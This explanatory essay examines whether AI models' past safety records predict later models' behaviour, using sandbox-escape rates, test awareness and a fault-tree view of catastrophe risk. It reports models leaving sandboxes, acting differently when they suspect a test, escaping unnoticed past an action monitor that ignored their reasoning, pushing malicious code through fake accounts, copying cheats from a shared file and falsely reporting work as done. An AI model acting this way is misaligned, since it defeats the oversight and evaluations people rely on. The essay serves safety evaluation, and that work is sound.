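A prediction of Mythos 5.2's rate based on Mythos 5 would have been wrong by a factor of more than twelve, while one based on Opus 5.5 would have been almost exact. Both models come from the same company, and an analyst could not have told in advance from the rates alone which was the better *reference class* (the group of past cases from which to take a rate). That would have required knowing what had changed in training. The wrong choice would have been harmless here because it overstated the danger, but a rise of the same size would have been just as hard to predict.

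Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Suppose training had changed nothing, and Mythos 5.2 leaves the sandbox at least 39% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in at least 92% of scenarios to produce a rate of 3.1%. Anthropic's internal readings connected awareness to a choice in only 43% of audit transcripts, far too few. AISI's 96% would be enough only if merely considering a test changed what the model does. Training therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, though these figures come from different tests and can't rule out test awareness as the explanation.

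Test awareness matters more when two models' scores are close. Suppose again that neither Opus 5.5 nor Mythos 5.2 leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and that Opus 5.5 suspects one in 36% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 43%, as in the audits. In the remaining scenarios, Opus 5.5 would leave the sandbox 5.2% of the time and Mythos 5.2 would leave it 5.4% of the time, so Mythos 5.2, the newer model, would now look slightly worse. The assumption that neither model leaves when it suspects a test is extreme, but the argument that a new model "scores as well" depends on rejecting it.

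A safeguard that worked on earlier models may also work less well on the next one. In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

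AISI ran this experiment on a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Most customers use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 45% rate therefore doesn't describe the product they use, but it does show that a developer can't copy a monitor's success rate from one model's safety case to the next.

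### When a model is safe because it is weak

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

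The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

Weakness is a perfectly good reason to think a model is safe, but it doesn't carry over to a stronger one. A dose assistant that can only print its proposals has a flawless record of never ordering a drug by itself. That record tells the hospital nothing about what the assistant will do once it can place orders. The risk of catastrophe has a similar structure:

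P(catastrophe) = P(model is able) × P(it acts harmfully, given that it is able) × P(nobody stops it, given that it acts).

Suppose the last two probabilities are 10% and 20%. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 2 in 100,000. If a later model has a 50% chance, the risk is 1 in 100, even though its behaviour and safeguards are no worse. A long record with weak models would not have revealed this increase in advance, because it contains almost no information about the last two probabilities.

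AI capabilities are growing quickly. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it is weak therefore have to repeat the argument for each new model, and eventually replace it with evidence about behaviour and safeguards.

### What carries over from one model to the next

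There is also evidence for continuity. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several companies made the same kind of mistake about simulated people. In the sepsis task, combining written safety requirements with an agent that had authority worked for all five models Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

The way failures arise seems to carry over from one model to another better than their rates do. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a single accepted cheat to the shared file raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. An analyst who had studied only the first model could have predicted that the other two would copy cheats, but not how often. Opus 5.5 was an exception and never copied one. Earlier models are therefore more useful for filling in a failure mode table than for estimating the probabilities in a fault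 tree.

Defenders can also argue that predictions of a break with the past are usually wrong, so the last model's rate is a sensible starting point. But a safety claim also has to hold in the rare cases when a break does occur. If one release in 20 brings a sudden rise in harmful behaviour, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time, but will have about a 40% chance of missing at least one rise over ten releases.

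Developers could publish forecasts to test how well earlier models predict the behavior of later ones. Before each release, they would use results from earlier models to predict a range for each of several rates, such as sandbox escapes and false reports of finished work. An outside group would then measure those rates in tests and, where possible, in use. If nearly all the results fell within narrow ranges over ten or more releases, the record of earlier models would deserve real weight for those measures. If the ranges had to be wide enough to include both 39% and 3.1%, that record would be of little use to a hospital deciding whether to install the next version. The series would also have to include some large increases in capability, because results from small increases can't show what happens after a large one.
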